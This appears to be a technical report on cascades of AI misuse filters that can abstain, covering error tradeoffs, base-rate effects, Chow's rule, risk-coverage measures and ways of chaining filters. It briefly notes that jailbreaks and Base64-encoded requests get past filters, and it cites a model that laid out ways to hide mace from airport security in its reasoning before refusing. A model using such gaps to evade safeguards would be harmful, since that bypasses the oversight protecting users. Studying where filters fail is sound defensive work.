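# Cascades of misuse classifiers that can abstain, and how correlated errors limit them

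## What misuse filters do and why one might let them abstain

A misuse classifier is a model or a rule that decides whether a request to an AI system, or an exchange with one, is harmful enough to block. Developers also call these classifiers guardrails, safeguards or supervisors; this report uses the term filter. A filter works outside the model that answers the user. Developers also train the answering model to refuse harmful requests, but that training leaves gaps. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, found that language models often answer requests that they classify as harmful when asked separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so up to 30% of the time, and Mistral Large did so more than half the time. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, also favour a separate filter for a practical reason, because a small specialised model costs less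 to retrain when a policy changes.

### What a filter reads and what it returns

An input filter reads only the request and can block it before the model writes anything. An output filter reads the answer, usually along with the request, because the same list of quantities and temperatures can be a harmless recipe or a hazard depending on the question. Many current filters do both jobs. A few also judge the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that some models write before they answer. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why that text matters with an example in which a model was asked about hiding mace from airport security. In its reasoning, the model described ways to conceal the mace, and then it refused in its final answer.

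A misuse filter often outputs a single word, "safe" or "unsafe", sometimes with a category of harm or a written explanation. The word is usually based on a numerical score. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) computes this score from the probabilities that a language model gives to "Safe" and "Unsafe" as its next word, rescaled to sum to one. The operator picks a threshold, and the system blocks whatever scores above it.

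The filter can make two kinds of error. It can clear a harmful case, which is a miss, or block a harmless one, which is a false refusal. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases it clears, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless cases it blocks. Most papers use the terms "false negative" for a miss and "false positive" for a false refusal. Raising the threshold reduces false refusals but adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

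Chegini and colleagues measured how steep this tradeoff can be. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to judge safety, let it reason before each judgment, and averaged the results over nine test sets.

| False refusal rate | Harmful cases caught | Harmful cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| 15.3% (default threshold of 0.5) | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| 5% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| 3% | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| 1% | 13.8% | 86.2% |

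Without the reasoning step, the same model caught 40.0% at a false refusal rate of 1%, almost three times as many, although it was less accurate at the default threshold. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to reasoning pushing the scores towards 0 and 1. Wrong verdicts then get scores as extreme as right ones, so no threshold can separate them.

### Why false refusals set the limit

Even a 1% false refusal rate is far too high for most services, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and a filter wrongly refuses 0.1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the filter blocks about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Even if it catches all 100 harmful requests, it blocks ten harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. If it catches only half, it blocks twenty. A filter that caught every harmful request would need a false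 refusal rate of 0.01% to bring the ratio down to one to one.

The general formula gives precision, the share of blocked cases that really are harmful. With π for the share of harmful cases in the traffic, t for the share of them that the filter catches and f for the false refusal rate:

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

In the example where the filter catches every harmful request, its precision is about 9%. On a test set that is half harmful, its precision would be 99.9%. Most published figures come from test sets roughly like that, which is why *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, recalculates precision for traffic that is 1%, 5% and 10% harmful.

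Figures from real traffic support this. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, cites measurements on user traffic of which a few percent was harmful. Precision was 77.7% for one Polish filter, 31.6% for another, and 11.4% for the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen3Guard series. In *TRACE*, a Qwen3Guard model of the same size has an F1-score (a combined measure of precision and the share of harm caught) of 85.47% on requests. The comparison is loose because the languages differ, but much of the gap arises because 57% of the requests in *TRACE* are harmful.

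The share of a filter's alerts that are correct, its precision, also depends on the kind of harmless traffic it sees. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers a related task, detecting AI agents that an attacker has taken over. At an attack rate of 2%, one of its detectors raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision was 11.7% when the harmless cases were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all chosen to look suspicious. In misuse filtering, the standard example of a suspicious-looking harmless request is a question about how to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its own filter wrongly flags 4.80% of such prompts. The paper presents this as a good result, and it is among the filters compared there, but it is 48 times the rate in the example above.

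### How far single filters fall short

Mariaccia and colleagues ran their benchmark, BELLS, on eleven systems in early 2025, using requests alone. Five were specialised filters. The other six were general language models with a short instruction to output 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. GPT-4 came first: it caught about 87% of harmful requests, whether plainly worded or disguised by a jailbreak (wording meant to slip past safeguards), with a false refusal rate of 1.5%. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, caught about two thirds of the plainly worded harmful requests and flagged 10.1% of the benign ones. LLM Guard caught roughly 80% of the jailbreaks and almost none of the plain requests, so it seems to have learned what a jailbreak looks like and little about harm. (The summary table in the paper appears to have the headings of its two detection columns exchanged; the figures by type of harm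 show which is which.)

The models in that test are now old, and GPT-4 had an advantage because Mariaccia and colleagues used it for the first round of labelling. A bigger problem here is that the test is too small to show whether any filter is good enough for traffic in which harm is rare. The benign set has 330 prompts, so a false refusal rate of 1.5% is about five mistakes. A filter that made no mistakes on them could still wrongly refuse 0.9% of benign prompts overall, nine times the rate in the example.

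*POLY-GUARD* is much larger, with over 100,000 examples from eight domains, and it covers 19 filters. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 75.9% of the violations in cybersecurity but only 3.8% of those based on the EU AI Act. On social media content, the filters averaged a precision of 70.1% and caught 47.9% of the harm. Kang and colleagues interpret this gap as a conservative bias toward avoiding false refusals, even if that means missing harm. The figures only partly support this interpretation, because the set is balanced between harmful and harmless examples, and a filter with those two averages would still block about 20% of the harmless ones. Kang and colleagues wrote the harmless examples to resemble harmful ones, so the rate should be lower on ordinary traffic.

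The newest of these benchmarks, *TRACE* (August 2026), tested 18 filters. The best-balanced one on requests was PolyGuard-8B, a model from Carnegie Mellon University and the research institute Ai2 that is unrelated to the similarly named benchmark. It missed 9.58% of the harmful requests and blocked 9.11% of the harmless ones. Filters did worse on answers, where the best-balanced one missed 10.60% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 14.76% of the harmless ones. When an attacker encoded the request, for instance in Base64, no filter's F1-score on requests exceeded 55%. Wu and colleagues took their labels from a majority vote of three language models, so some of the apparent errors may be errors in the labels. Even if half of PolyGuard-8B's false refusals were labelling errors, it would still block about 4.5% of harmless requests. At a base rate of 1 harmful request in 10,000, that would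 mean about 450 wrongly blocked requests for each harmful one.

### A third answer

A filter with one threshold has to give a verdict on every case, even when its score barely favors either answer. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of filters that read a model's internal activations, shows the errors that can result. At thresholds carried over from other data, its main detectors blocked most of the harmless requests that shared a topic with harmful ones. Other classifiers in the study blocked fewer of these harmless requests but missed many harmful ones. The paper concludes that a filter working alone needs either a validated boundary or an explicit policy for abstaining.

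A filter abstains when it returns neither "block" nor "clear". In the simplest version, the operator sets two thresholds, and the filter blocks cases that score above the upper one, clears those below the lower one and abstains on those in between. Each case it abstains on must then go to a stronger filter that would be too slow or too expensive to run on everything, to a person, or to a default rule that either blocks all such cases or clears them all. People are the scarcest resource in the system. If a service gets a million requests a day and its filter abstains on 1% of them, reviewers would have 10,000 cases a day to read.

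A filter that may abstain has a coverage, the share of cases it answers, and a selective risk, its error rate on those cases. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) represents such a filter as a pair of functions, f, which gives the verdict, and g, which is 1 if the filter answers and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is then the average of g. Selective risk is the average of (error × g), divided by coverage, where error is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one.

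Ten invented requests make this concrete. Four are harmful and six are harmless.

| Request | Score | Truth | One threshold at 0.5 | Abstaining between 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | harmful | block | block |
| B | 0.88 | harmful | block | block |
| C | 0.64 | harmless | block (false refusal) | abstain |
| D | 0.58 | harmful | block | abstain |
| E | 0.55 | harmless | block (false refusal) | abstain |
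| F | 0.41 | harmless | clear | abstain |
| G | 0.22 | harmless | clear | clear |
| H | 0.15 | harmless | clear | clear |
| I | 0.09 | harmful | clear (miss) | clear (miss) |
| J | 0.03 | harmless | clear | clear |

With one threshold the filter answers all ten and gets three wrong, an error rate of 30%. With abstention it answers six and gets one wrong. Coverage is 60% and selective risk is 1 in 6, about 17%.

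The improvement is real, but selective risk can make it look larger than it is because it combines two kinds of error that moved in opposite directions here. Among the cases the filter answers, the rate of false refusals fell from two in six to none in three, while the rate of misses rose from one in four to one in three. The filter is confident and wrong about request I, so it doesn't abstain, and no later stage can correct the error. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls this kind of error a "silent" failure.

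Selective risk also leaves out what happens to C, D, E and F. If a second filter judges all four correctly, the whole system makes one error in ten. If the default is to clear them, it makes two, both misses. If the default is to block them, it makes four, one more than with no abstention. Selective risk is 1 in 6 all three ways. Clearing every abstained case gives the same verdicts as a single threshold at 0.7, and blocking every one gives the same verdicts as a single threshold at 0.3, so abstaining helps only if the case reaches a judge who can tell C from D.

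### Cascades and ensembles

A cascade runs filters in order, and each later filter receives only the cases that an earlier one passes on. *A Fast Hybrid Cascade Network for Voxel-based 3D Object Classification* (2020) describes the basic form, in which each stage classifies the objects it can with high confidence and leaves the uncertain ones to the next. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) uses a different rule in its two-stage cascade for detecting whether a model has refused a request. If a small classifier finds a refusal, that result is final, and everything else goes to a larger language model.

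In an ensemble, by contrast, every member sees every case, and their outputs are combined by a rule such as an average or a vote. Chegini and colleagues built one by averaging a model's scores with and without its reasoning step. On one test set for hallucination detection, at a false positive rate of 1%, the average caught 79.2% of the faulty answers, compared with 70.6% and 26.6% for the two modes alone. The usual argument for a cascade is that it avoids most of the work of running every member on every case. *Multi-Stage Classifier Design* (2012) describes a cascade that used sensors rather than text. It sent only about half of the cases to the second stage, yet came close to the accuracy of a system that used all its sensors on every case.

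Adding filters does not always reduce errors. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared an ensemble for detecting AI-generated images with one of the single detectors available. The ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times as high, so with 1% of images synthetic, its precision was 12.8%, compared with 56.5% for the single detector. A cascade can instead miss too many targets. *Optimal Reserve Price for Online Ads Trading Based on Inventory Identification* (2017) gives an example with ten stages, in which only flagged cases move on and each stage catches 95% of its targets and wrongly flags 52% of the rest. Multiplying the rates shows that the full cascade wrongly flags 0.14% of non-targets but catches only 60% of targets. This calculation assumes that the stages err independently, which may well be false for filters trained on similar examples.

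We can therefore tell little about how well a chain will work from the number of filters and their individual error rates. In the toy example, a second filter helps if it can separate C and E from D. If it flags the same harmless requests for the same reasons, the first filter's abstention brings no benefit. Request I gets through unless another filter both receives it and classifies it as misuse. Is a chain of filters safer than its best single member when both misses and false refusals count, and what must be true of the members' errors on individual requests for that to hold?

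## How a single filter decides when to abstain

The band from 0.3 to 0.7 in the toy example was arbitrary. An operator who can assign a number to how bad each outcome is can calculate where the band should begin and end. This method is usually called Chow's rule, and *Classification with Abstention under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) credits it to a 1970 paper by Chow.

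### Chow's rule

Say that a false refusal costs 1, a miss costs L and an abstention costs d, and that a request has probability p of being harmful. Clearing the request costs L if it is harmful and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost is pL. Blocking costs 1 if the request is harmless, so the expected cost is 1 − p. Abstaining costs d whatever the truth is. Clearing therefore beats abstaining when pL < d, and blocking beats abstaining when 1 − p < d. The cheapest policy is:

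- clear when p < d/L
- block when p > 1 − d
- abstain in between

Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false refusal and an abstention is a twentieth as bad, so L = 100 and d = 0.05. The filter then clears a request if the probability of misuse is below 0.0005 and blocks it if the probability is above 0.95.

| Probability of harm | Cost of clearing | Cost of blocking | Cost of abstaining | Cheapest |
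|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.9998 | 0.05 | clear |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.05 | abstain |
| 0.50 | 50.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 | abstain |
| 0.97 | 97.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 | block |

The cutoffs are uneven because clearing a harmful request is worse than blocking a harmless one. The filter can block a request when it is 95% sure the request is harmful, but it has to be 99.95% sure a request is harmless before clearing it.

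Raising d narrows the band from both ends. The ends meet when d/L = 1 − d, which gives d = L/(L + 1), or about 0.99 for L = 100. At or above that value of d, the band vanishes and the filter goes back to a single threshold at p = 1/(L + 1), about 0.0099 for L = 100. If both errors have a loss of 1, the band vanishes at d = 1/2. *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction* (Balsubramani, 2016) finds the same limit for a weighted vote among classifiers.

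The hardest of these penalties to set is probably d, the penalty for abstaining. It has to cover a reviewer's time or a second filter's computation, the delay to the user, and the errors that the next judge will still make. *RADE* (2026), a framework for costing language model deployments, assigns separate costs to retries, human review and each class of failure. Chow's rule uses one d for every request, so it sets the penalty too low for requests that the next judge would also get wrong.

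### Scores are not yet probabilities

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that 95% of the requests a filter scores at 0.95 should be harmful. Raw scores are rarely calibrated, partly because developers train filters on data with a far higher share of harm than real traffic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast classifiers, gives a correction that multiplies the odds of every prediction by the ratio of the new base odds to the old ones. In its example, the unsafe share rises from 20% of the training posts to 35% of the traffic, so the ratio is about 2.15.

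The same correction is drastic when harm is rare. If a filter is calibrated on data that is half harmful and then used where 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the odds of harm it assigns must be divided by 9,999. In terms of the original scores, Chow's cutoffs of 0.0005 and 0.95 become about 0.833 and 0.999995. A request that scores 0.8, which looks like a fairly confident "unsafe", is therefore cleared. The upper cutoff is so close to 1 that a test set of a few thousand examples is too small to check whether the filter's scores are reliable there.

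This correction also assumes that only the mix of traffic has changed, and that harmful requests still look the way they did in training. New jailbreaks break that assumption. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of language models used as judges, notes that calibration commonly degrades when the data shift. The usual remedy is to recalibrate on labelled examples from the new traffic, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites a result that 50 can be enough to recover most of the loss. That won't work for rare misuse, because if 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 50 has about a 0.5% chance of containing at least one.

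### Risk and coverage

An operator who doesn't trust the scores as probabilities can still use them to rank requests by confidence. The filter answers the requests above a cutoff the operator chooses and abstains on the rest. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every cutoff gives the risk-coverage curve. Balsubramani shows that, in his setting, penalizing each abstention and limiting how many are allowed lead to the same set of best tradeoffs, so an operator who can't choose a value for the penalty d can set a limit on abstentions instead.

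The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) reduces the curve to one number. With N cases in order of confidence, and R(k) for the error rate among the top k:

AURC = (R(1) + R(2) + … + R(N)) / N

A smaller area is better, and a random order gives an area equal, on average, to the filter's overall error rate. Ranking the ten invented requests by how far each score lies from 0.5 gives the order J, A, I, B, H, G, C, F, D, E, and the single threshold gets I, C and E wrong. Risk is zero after two answers, rises to one in three after the third (request I), falls to one in six after six, and ends at three in ten. The area is 0.20, compared with 0.30 for a random order. If the filter had been least confident about request I, with everything else unchanged, the area would have been half as large, at 0.10.

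*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured such curves for general language models used as content moderators, on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. The table gives each model's error rate on the items it answers.

| Model | Answers everything | Answers 80% | Answers 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
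| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Abstention lowers every model's error rate, but by very different amounts. Answering only half the items cuts Qwen2.5-32B's error rate by two thirds, but OLMo-2-7B's by less than a quarter. Gemma-2-9B has a lower error rate than Qwen2.5-7B when both answer every item, but about the same rate when both answer half.

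Hu also found that all six models were overconfident, and that dividing each model's log-odds by one fitted constant cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. This doesn't change the order of the items, so the figures in the table stay the same. Recalibration can put Chow's cutoffs in the right place, but errors made with high confidence still rank near the top.

### Separate limits on misses and false refusals

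Like selective risk, the curve counts misses and false refusals together, which matters most when harm is rare. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that clears everything has an error rate of 0.01% and an AURC of about 0.0001, which looks close to perfect. In a less extreme case from Hu, OLMo-2-7B misses 54% of harmful items. It still has the lowest expected cost of the six models when at most 5% of traffic is harmful and both errors are weighted equally, because it rarely flags anything harmless. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) likewise argues that average error is not necessarily what a developer should minimise.

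A high L in Chow's rule solves part of this problem, but someone has to choose L, and few operators could justify choosing 100 over 1,000. Kalan and colleagues instead have the operator set two limits, the largest acceptable miss rate and the largest acceptable false refusal rate. Their method learns one region that must contain nearly all the harmful cases, say 95%, and another that must contain nearly all the harmless ones. The classifier abstains where the regions overlap, and training makes the overlap as small as the limits allow.

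Each error rate here is a share of all the cases in its class, including those on which the classifier abstains. In the toy example, the filter misses only request I with or without abstention, so the miss rate is one in four in both cases. The limits on these rates also mean the same thing when the base rate changes, but the amount of abstention can change. If harm is rare, nearly all abstentions are on harmless requests.

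Suppose we allow one miss among the four harmful toy requests and no false refusals. The filter can then clear everything below 0.58 and block everything above 0.64. It abstains only on C and D, half as many as with the band from 0.3 to 0.7, and makes the same single error. If we allow no misses, the lower cutoff has to drop to 0.09 to include request I in the band, and the filter abstains on seven of the ten requests.

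Kalan and colleagues tested their method with both limits at 5%. The better of its two neural network versions abstained on 26% of patients in a spinal dataset, 43% of simulated gamma-ray telescope events and 45% of speech sounds. An earlier method by Lei abstained on 35%, 60% and 56%. The new method needed to abstain on only 1.7% of a motor-fault dataset. None of the tests used misuse data, so they show little about how often a misuse filter would need to abstain, except that the rate varies widely with how well the classes separate.

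Average error rates in these tests sometimes slightly exceeded the limit, as the theory allows. The proven guarantee adds a margin to each class's limit, and this margin shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of training examples in that class. Harmful examples are usually scarcer, so the guarantee on the miss rate is usually looser. Allowing no margin can make a filter useless. Kalan and colleagues construct a case in which every available rule that stays strictly under both limits abstains on everything, although rules that exactly meet the limits need no abstention.

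### Which signal to use

All of these methods need a measure of how doubtful a case is. Using the filter's own score takes no extra computation. Hu compared three such measures from one model: the probability of the answer it chose, the confidence it stated on a scale from 1 to 10, and the agreement among five sampled answers. Answer probability gave the lowest AURC for all six models. For Qwen2.5-32B, the AURC was 0.048 with answer probability, 0.067 with stated confidence and 0.115 with agreement. Some services don't reveal answer probabilities, and stated confidence is the better substitute there.

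A filter's own score may not reveal its errors, because whatever made the filter wrong may also have made it confident. Disagreement between different models could. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) describes an algorithm that starts with a finite set of rules and answers only when all of them agree. Otherwise it abstains, learns the true label and discards every rule that was wrong. If the set contains a rule that is always correct, the algorithm never makes an error, and it abstains at most once for each rule it discards. With a million rules, it could abstain up to 999,999 times, but a variant that tolerates a single mistake abstains at most 2,000 times.

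Nobody can guarantee that at least one of three or four trained filters is always correct. If they all miss a new jailbreak, they all label it "clear" and the system does not abstain. Hu's weak result for agreement came from five answers by the same model, so it doesn't settle how useful disagreement is in practice.

The remaining option is to train a second model to predict whether the filter is right. Hu describes a 2026 system by Bachar and colleagues that uses a language model's answer probabilities, entropy and stated confidence to learn when to escalate to a human moderator. Such a system still depends on the language model's signals of its own uncertainty, which a predictor that reads the request itself does not need.

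### CorrectGuard

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested predictors of this kind at Microsoft. Privacy rules often prevent staff from reading user requests, so staff can see what a filter decided but can't check whether it was right. In CorrectGuard, a separate model reads the request and the filter's verdict and estimates the probability that the verdict is correct.

The experiment used 13 public datasets covering harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injection, attempts to extract information and harmless requests, with up to 6,000 examples from each. Faulkner and colleagues trained the predictors on 12 datasets, tested them on the remaining one and repeated this until each had been the test set. They did this for three filters: IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. The filters performed poorly on these datasets, missing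 59%, 46% and 49% of the harmful cases respectively, with false refusal rates of 10%, 7% and 6%.

Some predictors were GPT-5.4 with instructions and ten labelled examples. The best of these judged whether Granite Guardian's verdicts were correct with 84% accuracy, compared with 58% for trusting every verdict. The figures were 79% and 68% for Qwen3Guard, and 83% and 69% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. When a filter can only block or clear a request, anyone who can tell whether its verdict is right can also tell whether the request is harmful. A correctness predictor is therefore a second misuse filter, and it helps to the extent that it is right where the first filter is wrong.

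GPT-5.4 returned only "correct" or "incorrect", so Faulkner and colleagues used other predictors to study abstention: three fine-tuned language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and small neural networks that read a numerical representation of the request. Ranking verdicts by the best predictor's score for each filter gave these results across the three filters:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
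| AURC without ranking | 0.33–0.44 |
| AURC with the best ranking | 0.17–0.22 |
| Decisions kept at 10% risk | 23.8–36.1% |
| Decisions kept at 15% risk | 37.5–52.0% |

The area falls by about half on datasets that the predictors had never seen, which is a real improvement, but the system still has to abstain on 64% to 76% of cases to bring the error rate down to 10%. A cruder predictor, which saw only a noisy binary fingerprint of each request to protect privacy, kept 14.4% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's decisions at that error rate and under 2% of the other two filters' decisions. Real traffic has a far higher share of ordinary requests, so the kept shares there could be very different. The error rate also counts misses and false refusals together, so the remaining errors could be mostly one or the other.

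The predictors' probabilities were much less accurate than their rankings. Faulkner and colleagues measured expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into ten bins by score and averages the gap between the predicted and actual share of correct verdicts. The lowest error was 0.206, for a fine-tuned Phi-4 model judging GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which means its predictions were off by about 20 percentage points on average. The highest was 0.354. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, this measure depends on how the bins are drawn, but errors this large make a cutoff like Chow's 0.0005 meaningless.

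Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend setting the threshold from a risk-coverage curve that the operator has validated, not from the probabilities themselves. It is hard to see how an operator would do this, because validating the curve takes labelled cases from the traffic in question, and the premise of CorrectGuard is that there are none. The 10% and 15% points in the table come from test data with known labels, so an operator who used the same thresholds on new traffic could get quite a different risk.

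### Confident errors

When the first filter to answer decides the outcome, a confident miss such as request I never reaches a later filter. The system's miss rate therefore can't be lower than the share of harmful requests that the first filter clears outright, however good the later filters are. Likewise, the false refusal rate can't be lower than the share of harmless requests that the first filter confidently blocks.

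Letting filters abstain can reverse their ranking. Suppose filter X misses 10% of harmful requests with a single threshold and filter Y misses 15%. When both can abstain, X still clears 8% of harmful requests because their scores are very low, while Y clears only 2% and abstains on the other 13%. If a perfect judge reviews every abstention, X still misses 8% and Y misses 2%. Y is therefore the better first filter, although it will probably send more cases to the judge.

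Tests of real filters suggest that such reversals are plausible. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, a filter that compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text. Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking unsafe cases above safe ones, with an average precision of 94.06 against LLaDA-Guard's 92.66. But it had a higher calibration error, 0.1384 against 0.0875, and made more errors with over 90% confidence. That error count includes both misses and false refusals, and 90% is a much weaker standard than the 99.95% that Chow's rule requires in the example above. An operator choosing a first filter would want to know what share of harmful test cases score below its actual lower cutoff, which neither accuracy nor AURC measures.

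## Ways of joining filters and the errors each produces

If the first filter's answer is final, later filters can't correct a confident miss. A system can also run every filter on every case. The table compares five ways of joining filters.

| Rule | What each filter reads | What decides the case | If the last filter abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-answer | Only the cases on which all earlier filters abstained | The first filter that doesn't abstain | A default rule or a person decides |
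| Veto | Every case that no earlier filter has flagged | Any flag blocks the case, and it clears if there is none | Normally counts as no flag, so the case clears |
| Screen-and-confirm | The first filter reads everything, the second only what the first flags | The first filter can clear a case, but only the second can block it | A default rule or a person decides |
| Score averaging | Everything | The average score, compared with a threshold | The system averages the remaining scores |
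| Escalation on disagreement | A group of filters reads everything, and a stronger filter reads what they disagree about | The group if enough members agree, otherwise the stronger filter | A default rule or a person decides |

### The first-answer rule

*IDK Cascades* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2017) describes a general version of the first-answer rule. The method adds a small component to each of several trained image classifiers. This component reads the classifier's output and either accepts the answer or returns IDK ("I don't know"). The simplest version returns IDK when the highest class probability is below a threshold. Another version uses entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the possible classes. After an IDK, the image goes to a classifier that is more accurate but needs more computation. The last classifier has to answer, although a person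 can take its place.

For a chain of misuse filters, the miss rate follows directly from the rule. The chain misses a harmful case if filter 1 clears it, or if filter 1 abstains and filter 2 clears it, and so on. Only one of these can happen to any given case, so the probabilities add up:

miss rate = P(1 clears) + P(1 abstains, 2 clears) + … + P(1 to N − 1 all abstain, N clears)

Each probability is a share of all harmful cases. The same sum over harmless cases, with "blocks" in place of "clears", gives the false refusal rate. If filter N can also abstain, the default rule adds its own misses or false refusals to these totals, as in the toy example.

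Wang and colleagues use a sum of this form as a training objective. For each image, they multiply together the earlier classifiers' probabilities of passing it on. (Their formula sets that probability to 1 for the last classifier as well, but it should be 0, because 1 would remove that classifier's errors from the sum.) Multiplying average rates over all the images instead would, in general, give the right answer only if the stages behave independently.

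Every term in the formula is zero or more, and adding a filter at the end of the chain leaves the existing terms unchanged. If the default is to block every case on which the existing filters abstain, a new filter can therefore only add misses, but it reduces false refusals by clearing some harmless cases that would have been blocked. If the default is to clear those cases, the new filter can only remove misses and add false refusals.

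### When two filters beat the second one alone

An operator with two filters could also drop the first and run the second on everything. Suppose filter 2 always answers. On harmful cases where filter 1 abstains, the cascade gives the same verdict as filter 2 alone. Where filter 1 clears a harmful case, the cascade misses it, but filter 2 might have blocked it. Where filter 1 blocks a harmful case, the cascade is right, but filter 2 might have cleared it. The difference between the two miss rates is therefore:

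cascade − filter 2 alone = P(1 clears, 2 would block) − P(1 blocks, 2 would clear)

The cascade's result differs from that of filter 2 alone only when filter 1 blocks a case that filter 2 would clear, or clears one that filter 2 would block. Among the cases on which the two filters differ, the cascade misses fewer harmful ones than filter 2 alone only if filter 1 blocks more of them than it clears, and it has fewer false refusals only if filter 1 clears more of the harmless ones than it blocks.

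*Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (Kolawole, Dennis et al., 2024) gives a single condition that counts both kinds of error together. A two-stage cascade is at least as accurate as its large model if the small model is wrong no more often than the large one would be on the cases the small model decides itself. This condition is too weak for misuse classifiers, because a cascade that misses more harm than its large model can still meet it by making fewer false refusals.

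Some invented numbers show how the two conditions work. Filter 1 can abstain and filter 2 always answers.

| Cases | Filter 1 blocks | Filter 1 abstains | Filter 1 clears | Filter 2 gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 70% | 28% | 2% | 5% |
| Harmless | 0.1% | 9.9% | 90% | 1% |

Assume that within each row the two filters behave independently. The cascade misses the 2% that filter 1 clears, plus 5% of the 28% on which it abstains:

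0.02 + 0.28 × 0.05 = 0.034, or 3.4%

It wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless cases at filter 1, plus 1% of the 9.9%:

0.001 + 0.099 × 0.01 = 0.00199, or about 0.2%

Filter 2 alone would miss 5% of harmful cases and wrongly block 1% of harmless ones, so the cascade does better on both. The conditions give the same result. Out of all harmful cases, filter 1 clears 1.9% that filter 2 would block (2% × 95%) and blocks 3.5% that filter 2 would clear (70% × 5%). The difference of 1.6 points equals the drop in the miss rate from 5% to 3.4%. Out of all harmless cases, filter 1 wrongly blocks about 0.1% that filter 2 would clear, but it clears 0.9% that filter 2 would block.

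In the same example, if the system uses only filter 1 and blocks every case that filter abstains on, it misses 2% and falsely refuses 10%. Adding filter 2 raises the misses by 1.4 points and cuts the false refusals by a factor of about 50.

The 3.4% figure assumes that the filters' errors are independent. Kolawole and colleagues prove, without that assumption, that the cascade's error rate is at most the large model's error rate plus the share of cases that the small model keeps and gets wrong. For harmful cases alone, this limit is 5% + 2% = 7%, so the cascade can miss more than filter 2 alone if the filters' errors coincide badly enough.

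Kolawole and colleagues call a rule for passing cases on "safe" if the share of cases that the small model keeps and gets wrong stays below a small tolerance, such as 1%. They typically set the threshold using about 100 validation examples. A tolerance measured over all traffic does not limit the share of harmful cases missed, because a first filter that clears everything would easily meet it. An operator would have to set the tolerance on harmful cases alone and collect enough of them to check it.

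### Choosing which cases to pass on

Most cascades pass a case on when the current model's confidence is low. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, show that the best rule also depends on the next model. If running model 2 has a cost c, the cascade should pass a case on when

P(model 2 is right) − P(model 1 is right) > c

Chow's rule is the special case in which model 2 is always right. More generally, looking only at model 1's confidence works well when model 2 is about equally likely to be right on every case, because then it is mainly model 1's chance of being right that varies. Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations where this approach can fail.

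A cascade that passes an input to its second model whenever the first has low confidence can do badly if the second model is a specialist. In one experiment, model 1 was a general image classifier, and model 2 was trained on all the dog images in the training set but as few as 2% of the others. The cascade kept sending model 2 difficult images of other things, which model 2 classified less accurately than model 1. A misuse cascade could have the same problem if its second filter were trained mainly on cyberattacks and the first passed it every chemistry question on which it had low confidence.

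Noisy labels can also make a second model unhelpful. Jitkrittum and colleagues assigned random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of the 100 classes of a standard dataset. Both models then did poorly on those classes, so passing these images on used computation without improving the result. Borderline requests could have the same effect in misuse filtering. If human reviewers label similar requests inconsistently, a second filter trained on those labels can learn little from them.

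In the remaining situation, the training and test data differ. The models were trained on data in which some classes had 500 images and others only 50, while the test set had equal numbers of images from each class. The larger model did better on the rare classes, but model 1's confidence was a poor indicator of which images belonged to them.

Jitkrittum and colleagues improved the results in all three situations with a small neural network that takes model 1's output and predicts where model 2 will do better. This network needs labelled examples and can overfit. When model 2 was trained on 8% of the non-dog images, the network's predictions worked on its own training data but generalised poorly.

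A good first filter therefore needs to identify its own likely errors, and high accuracy doesn't guarantee that. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B had subpar results on its own but worked better as a first stage than its accuracy would predict, because it was better at checking whether its own answers were right.

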